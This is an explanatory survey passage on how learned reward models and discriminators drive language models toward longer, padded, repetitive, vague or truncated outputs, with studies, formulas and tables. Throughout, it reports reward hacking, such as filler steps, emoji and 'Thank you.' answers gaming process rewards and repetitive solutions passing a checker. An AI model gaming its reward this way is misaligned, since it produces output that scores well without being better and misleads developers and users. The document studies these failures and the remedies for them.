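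## Longer answers from learned reward models

Large language models give longer answers as they train with RLHF. Researchers have documented this far better than any drift towards short text in language GANs, for which the evidence is thin. A reward model rates each answer once, as a whole, so the sign of a per-word reward doesn't explain the lengthening. The cause is in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

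### How a mild preference grows

People who compare two answers often prefer the longer one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, attribute trained models' verbosity largely to this preference. They describe verbosity as the most common form of reward hacking, in which training raises the learned reward without improving the output.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the better answer was also the longer one in three public collections of comparisons. The preference for longer answers was mild in the two collections based on human judgments. The better answer was longer 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6% of the time on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decide which answer counts as better. The rate was highest, at 63.1%, in RLCD, a collection of dialogues without human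 judgments, in which a language model was instructed to write a better and a worse reply.

A reward model usually learns from such comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two rewards into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred})=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

Suppose that length is the only thing the reward model learns and that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. The fitted reward of the longer answer is then higher by log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. Training a language model against this small difference enlarges it. For a fixed reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible language model writes each answer with probability

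$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Singhal and colleagues set the penalty's strength, β, to 0.04. At the optimum for that value, a reward difference of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 306, so a model that started out writing the long and short answers equally often would write the long one 99.7% of the time. With a penalty three times as strong, it would still do so 87% of the time. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but because the reward model stays fixed, its bonus for length doesn't shrink as long answers become common.

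Real reward models learn more than length, though sometimes not much more. The reward model for WebGPT picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of test comparisons, less than six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between its rewards and answer length averaged 0.72, so length accounted for roughly half of the variation in reward. The average correlations for Stack Exchange and RLCD were 0.55 and 0.67.

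Singhal and colleagues traced this to a small set of easy examples. For most comparisons, the reward model gave the two answers nearly equal scores throughout its training. When it strongly favoured one answer, it usually chose the longer one, and this also held when its choice was wrong.

The language model itself is trained last. Its sampled answers to the same prompt already differ in length, so nearly every batch contains longer answers for the update to reinforce. A sound argument that the model rarely produces gets little reinforcement, as happened to low-ranked words in the translation simulation.

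### The length-only reward

Singhal and colleagues trained Llama-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, against these reward models. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the model. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To see how much of the increase in reward came from longer answers, they sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Suppose that answers of 100 to 120 tokens receive −0.3 and answers of 220 to 240 tokens receive 0.3, both before and after training. If training moves the model from the first band to the second, its average reward rises by 0.6 although the reward within each band hasn't changed.

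Reward gains among answers of similar length made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With the stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit, so they could not get much longer.

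The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\ell(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length and $L$ a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. As a check, they also took eight answers from the untrained starting model and kept the longest. Simulated judges, built from OpenAI's language models, compared each system's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per task. The table gives the share of comparisons each system won, with its average length in tokens.

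| Task | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack Exchange | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on every task. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may like long answers, but that alone doesn't explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than the answers trained on length but won less often, so training for length must have changed something besides length. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty blocked repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the length-only reward won only 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The sharpening that policy gradient can cause under any reward may also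 have contributed.

Attempts to stop answers from growing longer during PPO had limited success. Singhal and colleagues tried strengthening the KL penalty, adding an explicit length penalty, rescaling rewards and leaving very long answers out of the updates. Answers still ended up longer than the starting model's, and the learned reward was always lower than under ordinary PPO. On WebGPT and Stack Exchange, training with the length penalty did not raise the reward at all.

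Changing the comparison data had larger but less predictable effects. The researchers discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the language model then wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on the balanced data was 52.6% accurate, barely better than guessing, so it had learned little beyond length. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward was still 0.62 after balancing.

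These experiments used one small model from 2023, public data and simulated judges. They show that a learned reward can be little more than a preference for length, but not how common this is among reward models in use now.

### Answers that doubled in length

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found the same growth with much newer models in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained two versions of Qwen3, an open language model from Alibaba, on prompts that people had given to chatbots, with the models' separate reasoning stage turned off. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that led a major leaderboard.

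They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Their remedy, called GR³, divides each reward by a number that grows with length before GRPO compares the answers:

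$$\hat r=\frac{r}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group and α is 0.33. If an answer of average length has a reward of 0.60, an answer twice as long needs 0.75 to come out equal. The comparison is with other answers to the same prompt, so a hard question that needs long answers isn't penalised for that.

The more common remedy subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token, so the model can raise its reward just as much by shortening a bad answer as a good one. Dividing the reward instead mostly avoids this, because shortening an answer whose reward is near zero barely changes that reward. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried subtraction at several strengths, answers shortened quickly and quality fell each time.

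The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, in which a language model acts as judge. Average length in tokens is in brackets.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled rewards | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |
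| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled rewards | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto and raised its score by 13.4 points. Most of the added text was padding, since training with rescaled rewards gave a higher score at almost the original length. On AlpacaEval, plain GRPO made the smaller model's answers 2.7 times as long and lowered its score by 6.2 points.

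Answers in the rescaled run grew longer at first, then became shorter once quality had levelled off. With α set to 1.0, answers became much shorter and improved little. The evidence comes from one research group and one reward model, and the judges may share some of that model's preferences.

### What recent reward models prefer

Li, Lou and colleagues attribute the growth to the reward model's bias towards long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), who tested the same reward model, seem to contradict this. In *One Bias After Another*, they examined five reward models, four of them recent, and reported that several of the recent ones penalise verbosity.

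Their test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem they collected a correct solution of about 171 words and a wrong one of about 184 words, both written by the same language model. They then told that model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length without changing the answer, and the padded version came to about 477 words. They measured how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the wrong one, and whether padding changes that.

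The researchers also measured the correlation between reward and length. The pooled figure is the correlation across answers to many prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The other figures are correlations within sets of 64 answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. DeBERTa is an older reward model from 2023.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats wrong | Padded correct beats wrong | Correlation, pooled | Same prompt, general questions | Same prompt, mathematics |
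|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one of similar length, but it picked the correct one 84% of the time when that solution was padded, which shows a preference for length. Padding lowered the accuracy of the four newer models by 7.5 to 25 points. The wrong solution was the same in both comparisons, so padding must have lowered the reward of the correct one in many cases. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for length.

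This result is narrower than a general preference for short answers. The test never directly compared the concise and padded correct solutions, and all four newer models still chose the padded correct solution over the wrong one more than half the time. In school mathematics, a solution three times as long has little to add. The rewriting may also have changed more than length, for example by introducing a mistake in an intermediate step.

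By contrast, the pooled correlations are positive for every model. They are hard to interpret because some prompts call for longer answers and also tend to receive higher rewards, and because better answers to a given prompt may be longer. Correlations within a single prompt better reflect the conditions under which a language model is trained, and for the newer models they are small and have mixed signs.

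The bias has therefore weakened, and it has reversed only for padded solutions to simple problems. The size of the change is hard to judge because the newer test used answers from different models and prompts. The newer models' correlations were 0.13 or less, compared with the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured, but even DeBERTa, which clearly prefers longer answers, reached only 0.17 and 0.30 in the newer test.

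A weak preference for length can still make answers much longer. Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that Li, Lou and colleagues used, has a correlation of 0.134 between length and reward on general questions. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its group's average gets, on a linear fit, an advantage of about 0.134. This advantage is small, but it favors longer answers on nearly every prompt, while the changes that would improve an answer differ from one prompt to the next. This may be how a nearly unbiased reward model doubled the length of Qwen3's answers. The preference may also be stronger among the longer answers that Qwen3 wrote later in training, which Fein and colleagues didn't test.

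### Removing one bias can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, studied how removing the reward for length affects a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the same Skywork reward model, subtracting λ from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each value of λ (0, 4 and 8). The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 8.

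| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is 0.5 when confidence carries no information and 1 when it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change the starting model's confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

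Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Several features of an answer raise the learned reward without making the answer better, and when developers remove the reward for one, training increases the others. Confidence is a likely substitute for length. Phrases that express doubt add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models also score them lower. Fein and colleagues found that opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points.

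The experiment doesn't prove that the rise in confidence caused the fall in accuracy. Per-token penalties like this one lowered quality in tests by Li, Lou and colleagues, so some answers may simply have lost useful content. The shift in confidence was also small compared with the 15-point loss on TriviaQA.

Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose posters other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, which suggests that a length penalty might also favour agreement with the user. But in the training experiment, the models' tendency to give in to users didn't change significantly.

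Tests on a fixed set of answers can't reveal such shifts reliably, and Lamparth and colleagues prove a version of this. The formula for the best language model above includes the starting model $\pi_0$, which a fixed test set doesn't measure. For example, if a reward model slightly prefers confident wording, training can't exploit the preference when the starting model always writes in the same tone, but will select the confident answers when its tone varies. The reward model gets the same test result in both cases. The proof constructs four starting models and applies the same correction to the reward model for each. The correction succeeds for the first, succeeds with a side effect for the second, shifts the bias to another feature for the third and goes too far for the fourth, although every score on the fixed test set is identical.

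Huang and colleagues (2025) adjust a trained reward model's scores so that, overall, they no longer depend on length. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this correction to the five reward models above, the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same general question, however, all four newer models then had a negative correlation, as low as −0.228. On mathematics problems, the correction made all four reward length more strongly. For one of them, the share of problems on which the highest-scoring of 64 solutions was correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

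Other corrections change the reward model itself. *ODIN* trains it with two outputs, one that follows length and one kept independent of length, and discards the length output before the language model trains. Fein and colleagues find the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates padded from concise solutions, and remove it. On their mathematics test, this raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy with padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to general questions, the correction improved the choices of four of the five models but worsened those of AllenAI-Llama-8B. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found that none had measured whether the trained language model became more confident.

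### Useful length and padding

Rewarding long answers isn't always a mistake, because some answers would be worse if they were shorter. An explanation with an example, for instance, is often better than one without. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may be more informative. A reward model is biased toward length to the extent that it scores longer answers above shorter ones of the same quality.

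The best evidence that longer answers can be useful comes from difficult mathematics. Li, Lou and colleagues trained a small reasoning model by rewarding correct final answers, without a learned reward model. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, it solved 41.0% of the problems with solutions that averaged 12,885 tokens. A version trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens solved 32.5%. On an easier collection, MATH500, the same limit cut the average solution from 5,788 to 1,438 tokens but lowered accuracy only from 87.2% to 86.5%. Most of the text in the long solutions to the easier problems was therefore unnecessary, but much of it was needed for the hard ones.

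Models that score reasoning one step at a time, called process reward models, can also fail to distinguish the two kinds of length. *CoLD* (2025) reports that these models tend to give longer steps higher scores even when the content and logic are unchanged. Systems that use these scores to choose the next step then write needlessly long solutions. CoLD adds a length penalty, uses a second network to estimate how much of each score is due to length, and trains the scoring model to be insensitive to length. On two collections of mathematics problems, this weakened the link between length and score and improved the choice of steps.

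Some of the length was padding, even on the hard problems. With rescaled rewards, the reasoning model solved 44.0% of the AIME problems, three percentage points more than with plain GRPO, and its solutions were about a third shorter.

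## Short, repeated and vague answers from learned reward models

Longer answers are the best-documented effect of learned rewards, but language models trained on other learned scores have left out details, added many empty steps or stopped before answering the question.

### Summaries that leave details out

A reward that only penalises errors encourages a model to write less. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used such a reward to train summarisers on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles in which each article's first sentence serves as a summary of the rest. An entailment classifier estimated the probability that the article supported everything in the generated summary. The summariser received the log of that probability once, at the end of the summary, together with a KL penalty.

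Suppose that each detail in a summary has a 10% chance of being unsupported, and that the classifier outputs 0.95 for a fully supported summary and 0.05 for any other. If the reward is the natural log of that output, a summary with one detail gets an average reward of −0.35. A summary with five details is fully supported only 59% of the time, and its average reward is −1.26. The four extra details add nothing to the reward when they are correct, so the easiest way to raise the reward is to leave them out. Short sentences had a similar advantage against a discriminator.

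Roit and colleagues trained two versions of an 11-billion-parameter summariser. The version with the stronger KL penalty also sampled at a lower temperature. Three raters answered yes-or-no questions about the qualities of each of 100 summaries per system.

| Training | Supported, by classifier | Average length in words | Supported, by raters | Covers the important points | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
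| Likelihood only | 63.9% | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Entailment reward, strong KL penalty | 83.2% | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment reward, weak KL penalty | 94.7% | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the summary had lost a detail, such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. Thirteen summaries had become broader, as when "landed in Florida" turned into "returned to Earth". Sixteen made a different claim. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

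In this case, the summaries were better even though they were 18% shorter, and raters found that they covered the important points more often. Raters also found only 23.6% of XSum's reference summaries fully supported by the article, so the likelihood-trained model had learned from unreliable examples. Many of the details that training removed were probably ones the model should not have added.

Models can also leave out too much detail. When the researchers gave the same reward and the strong KL penalty to a model with 220 million parameters, its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. Models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed length only slightly. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model gives less informative summaries a lower probability, so the KL penalty discourages them more strongly.

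The classifier's own errors limited the gains in accuracy, because the reward can only discourage errors that the classifier detects. Most raters found 39 of the 100 summaries from the best system unsupported. In 28 of these, the fault was a small invented detail, such as a name, a number or a job title, and the classifier had accepted most of them.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether combining several reward models would prevent such side effects. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, turned each into a reward model and averaged the five scores. Averaging helps if the models make different mistakes. But on XSum with an entailment reward, summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether training used one reward model or all five. Eisenstein and colleagues think short answers are a simple strategy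 that every reward model scores highly, which would explain why averaging helped only slightly on this task.

### Adding up the scores of steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. If training adds up these scores and they are mostly positive, adding steps raises the total, just as adding words does when every word earns a positive reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, where they used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The model received 5 points for a correct answer plus the sum of its step scores, each between 0 and 1. Six empty steps that score 0.9 each earn 5.4 points, more than the correct answer does.

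The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. In one solution from Gao and colleagues, the first steps are "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which score 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps are a single word or an emoji. The last ones, "ready" and "nothing", still add 0.12 and 0.13 to the total. The whole solution scored 146.42 points, which takes well over a hundred steps.

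Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With the summed step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after the first pass over the data and dropped further in later passes. Gao and colleagues also edited correct solutions by hand and found that appending nonsense steps or repeating a middle step raised the total score far above the original's. A fixed penalty per step didn't reverse this.

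They then tried two changes to the reward. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing and one that scores 0.12 loses 0.78, so filler can't raise the total. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and ignores the last step. For a solution of $K$ steps with scores $r_1,\ldots,r_K$, the total is

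$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\cdots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1,$$

which doesn't depend on the number of steps. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The changes stopped the damage, but even together they gained less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone.

A model can also collect more reward by dividing one large step into many small ones, which increases the amount of text that earns a reward. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) points out this weakness in a training method that recognises steps by written labels such as "Step 2".

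### Replacing the sum with the minimum

One wrong step usually makes a solution wrong, however good the other steps are. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores a solution by its worst step. The table compares this rule with summing the step scores, using invented numbers. The third step of the full solution scores lower because it is the difficult one.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
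|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Full solution plus ten restatements | the same, then ten of 0.9 | 11.8 | 0.4 |
| Plan without any calculation | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sum ranks the padded solution first. Under the minimum, padding doesn't raise the score, but the two responses that avoid the difficult step score highest. In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth version of the minimum, which weights every score and gives the lowest score the largest weight. At their setting, the difficult step in the full solution gets 93% of the weight.

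The two rules also assign credit differently within a solution. Cheng and colleagues give an example of a nine-step solution from training. It begins with three planning steps, which scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. Several later steps were wrong and had negative scores. When a step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, the planning steps get 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the other six get negative credit. An update then makes planning more likely and calculating less likely. With the smooth minimum, all nine steps get negative credit, and the first wrong step's is the most negative.

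Training with summed scores produced models that only wrote plans for solving problems. In one printed response to a trigonometry problem, seven headings describe which identities to apply and in what order, but the model never substitutes a number. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five sets of mathematics problems before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by step 80.

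With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% it reached when the researchers rewarded only correct final answers. Both figures come from the best version saved during training. In longer runs, the reward from step scores kept rising after about 270 training steps, while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing.

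Such answers score well because the reward model reads a solution from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." as a step cannot reflect that nothing follows. A discriminator that reads the finished text can learn to detect the missing ending. The minimum probably worked at first because the model began by writing full solutions, and the easiest way to raise its score was to fix their worst steps. Cheng and colleagues delayed the problem by checking the final answers to a tenth of the training problems and adding a reward for correct ones. This version reached 53.3%.

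The baseline, rather than the step scores, caused another kind of very short solution, one with a single step. In one variant, the researchers subtracted an average step score from every step. Subtracting a positive amount at every step penalizes each additional step, which a single baseline for the whole solution does not do. Since a double line break marks the end of a step, the model stopped using line breaks and wrote its whole solution as one very long step, which the reward model could no longer check step by step.

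Cheng and colleagues also saw plain repetition. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of step scores, at twice their usual weight, and rewards for correct answers. At training step 361, the answer checker began to accept some long and highly repetitive solutions as correct. By training step 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Giving those solutions no reward didn't help much, because the model began repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the researchers' measure of repeated text couldn't detect.

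The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models trained on mathematics either added many correct but unnecessary steps or wrote extremely few steps. Neither change led to more correct answers.

### Vague answers and familiar ones

A vague answer can mention many aspects of a question without explaining any of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses pairs of rewritten answers to study whether reward models favour such answers. A language model is prompted to broaden an answer by touching on more considerations without giving enough detail about them. It is then prompted to make the vague version concrete again by going deeper into the aspect most relevant to the question, at roughly the same length. If a reward model scores the vague version higher, length can't explain the preference. Without this control, a preference for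 vagueness could be mistaken for a bias towards long answers, because a list of considerations often takes more words than one good explanation.

People's taste for familiar wording could also make answers more generic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people who compare answers systematically prefer typical text to novel text, so the loss of variety begins in the comparison data and not only in the training algorithm. Training can amplify this preference, as it can a mild preference for length. Suppose that people choose a familiar answer over an equally good unfamiliar one 60% of the time, and that the reward model learns this preference exactly. If a model initially gave the familiar answer 10% of the time, training it to the optimum with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 would raise that to 86%.

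The guide recommends Verbalized Sampling as a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks for several responses with a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this with asking for all possible answers. When the models could list up to 100 answers per question, asking for all of them covered 92.4% of the valid answers with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% and 77.6%, respectively. Asking for probabilities therefore seems to add little to a request for a full list.

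These results show that a model can still produce many different answers when asked for them together. Some of the lost variety may therefore come from how the model responds to a request for one answer, rather than from a loss of ability. The results don't test the argument about human taste, because asking for a list would increase variety whatever had reduced it.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) gives a dated example of generic output in fiction. Hamilton collected 4,374 stories by giving three OpenAI models the same 1,458 prompts. Each prompt asked for a story, a folktale or a political allegory by an author whose gender, ethnicity, education and sexual orientation varied. Hamilton then used software to group the stories by shared vocabulary and themes, which left a story ungrouped if it resembled few others.

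Most stories from the two older models did not fit into any coherent group. Many more stories from the newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, fell into recognisable groups, such as one with the key words "kofi, tree, village, man". The names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred regardless of the kind of author the prompt described.

Hamilton suspects that too much preference training caused the repetition, but the comparison can't establish this. OpenAI had used RLHF on text-davinci-003, one of the two older models, and that model's stories didn't cluster in the same way. OpenAI also trained gpt-3.5-turbo further for conversation, which may have narrowed its style. All three models are now several generations old.

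### Which way the answers drift

The clearest sign that the reward determines whether outputs get shorter or longer comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained T5-large models to write summaries under two different rewards. The summaries got shorter when the reward measured factual support, and doubled in length when it came from human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The texts differed between the two tasks, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

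Roit and colleagues compared different systems' summaries of the same Reddit posts. The likelihood-trained summariser wrote 27.7 words on average, and the version trained on factual support wrote 26.6. An earlier system that OpenAI researchers had trained on human comparisons wrote 37.1. The two comparisons have different weaknesses, but their results go in the same direction.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation. A reward model compresses many qualities of an answer into one number, which often reflects superficial features such as length or formatting. Training amplifies these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. This explanation fits the cases above, but it doesn't predict which feature a given reward model will favour, or whether answers will become longer or shorter.

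Human comparisons don't always predict this drift either. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model on comparisons of helpfulness, the share of its answers containing a list rose to about 50% under the averaged reward. In the comparison data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, so people had shown no preference for them. The reward model may have learned to associate lists with higher scores in another way, for example from its pretraining or from features that tend to accompany lists. To predict the drift, developers need to check which features of the language model's own answers correlate with the score.

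Models can also produce shortened outputs without a learned reward. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, rewarded a model for correctly predicting which of two research ideas would score better on a benchmark. A reward for the prediction alone gives a guess the same credit as a careful argument that reaches the same answer. In their early experiments, the model often wrote incomplete reasoning before its prediction, so they first trained it on examples of complete reasoning.

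## Frozen and refitted discriminators for large language models

Since 2025, several groups have trained large language models against discriminators, as in a language GAN. Two of these groups also ran the same training with a frozen discriminator, which tests the earlier argument that freezing lets a generator exploit the discriminator's score.

### Imitating GPT-5 from its answers

Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. When a company sells access to the teacher but not to its internal probabilities, researchers can collect only its answers, and the usual method is likelihood training on those answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which adds a discriminator. The generators were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Answers from OpenAI's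 GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 chat prompts replaced human text.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the generator with an extra output that gives one score for a prompt and its answer. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, one from the teacher ($y_T$) and one from the generator ($y_G$), and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_G)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The discriminator's loss is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, with the teacher's answer always counted as the preferred one. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same and 0.20 when the teacher's scores 1.5 higher. The score can be any number and serves directly as the generator's reward in GRPO, which here compares eight answers to each prompt.

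Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derived the best possible score for this loss. Take two answers, $a$ and $b$, to the same prompt. The teacher writes $a$ and the generator $b$ with probability $p(a)q(b)$, and the reverse happens with probability $p(b)q(a)$. The best difference between the two scores is the log of the ratio of these probabilities, which gives

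$$D^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. This leaves the log ratio from the earlier table of rewards, so freezing this discriminator removes the entropy term that favours variety.

The KL penalty could partly replace the entropy term, but Chi and colleagues set its strength to 0.001. A tenfold rise in an answer's probability then adds about 0.0023 to the penalty, which is tiny compared with rewards that GRPO has rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

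### The warm-up and the toy experiment

Like SeqGAN, GAD depends on likelihood training. In a warm-up of one pass over the data, the generator trains on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell them from the generator's. Two passes of adversarial training follow. To judge the results, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each prompt and scored it alongside the generator's, with 50 meaning that it rated the two equally. The Qwen2.5 generator with 7 billion parameters scored 49.2 after likelihood training alone and 50.8 with GAD. Without the generator's warm-up, GAD scored 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could too easily tell the generator's answers from the teacher's. Without the discriminator's warm-up, GAD scored 49.0, no improvement on likelihood training alone.

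The pairwise loss also did better than the ordinary classification loss that SeqGAN used, by 48.9 to 47.9 with the 3-billion-parameter generator. A discriminator larger than the generator didn't help. In almost every comparison with the starting model or the likelihood-trained one, human annotators preferred GAD's answers in more than half of cases and the other model's in fewer than 30%.

In a toy experiment, the teacher drew numbers between 0 and 9 from a distribution with several peaks, and the generator could produce only a single bell-shaped distribution. Likelihood training spread the generator's probability over all the numbers, while adversarial training concentrated it on the part of the teacher's distribution that the generator could match. If the teacher's peaks were at 2 and 7, for example, a likelihood-trained generator would often produce 4 or 5, which the teacher would rarely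 produce, and an adversarially trained one would mostly produce numbers near one peak.

Chi and colleagues regard this as an advantage for a small model that cannot reproduce everything its teacher does. But a generator that settles on one of two equal peaks has lost half the teacher's variety, which is partial mode collapse. The toy experiment doesn't show how much variety the chat models lost. The closest measurement in the language experiments is how much each generator's wording overlaps with the teacher's. The likelihood-trained generator shared more short word sequences with GPT-5 than the GAD generator did, but its answers scored lower, so GAD's higher scores didn't come from copying stock phrases.

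### A frozen discriminator and very long answers

To test a frozen discriminator, Chi and colleagues gave the generator one pass of likelihood training, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 training steps, the generator was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GPT-5's answers to the test prompts averaged 329 tokens, and the cap was 1,536. In the run with a refitted discriminator, length remained stable for thousands of steps.

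The earlier argument about accumulating evidence implies that answers should have become shorter, but they got longer. This may have happened because the frozen discriminator had trained mostly on answers of ordinary length, so its scores for much longer answers were extrapolations. If the score rose slightly with length in the ordinary range, the generator could have followed that trend to much longer answers. The scores of a large neural network don't show whether this happened, but it is easier to check with a simpler discriminator.

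### A discriminator with eight features

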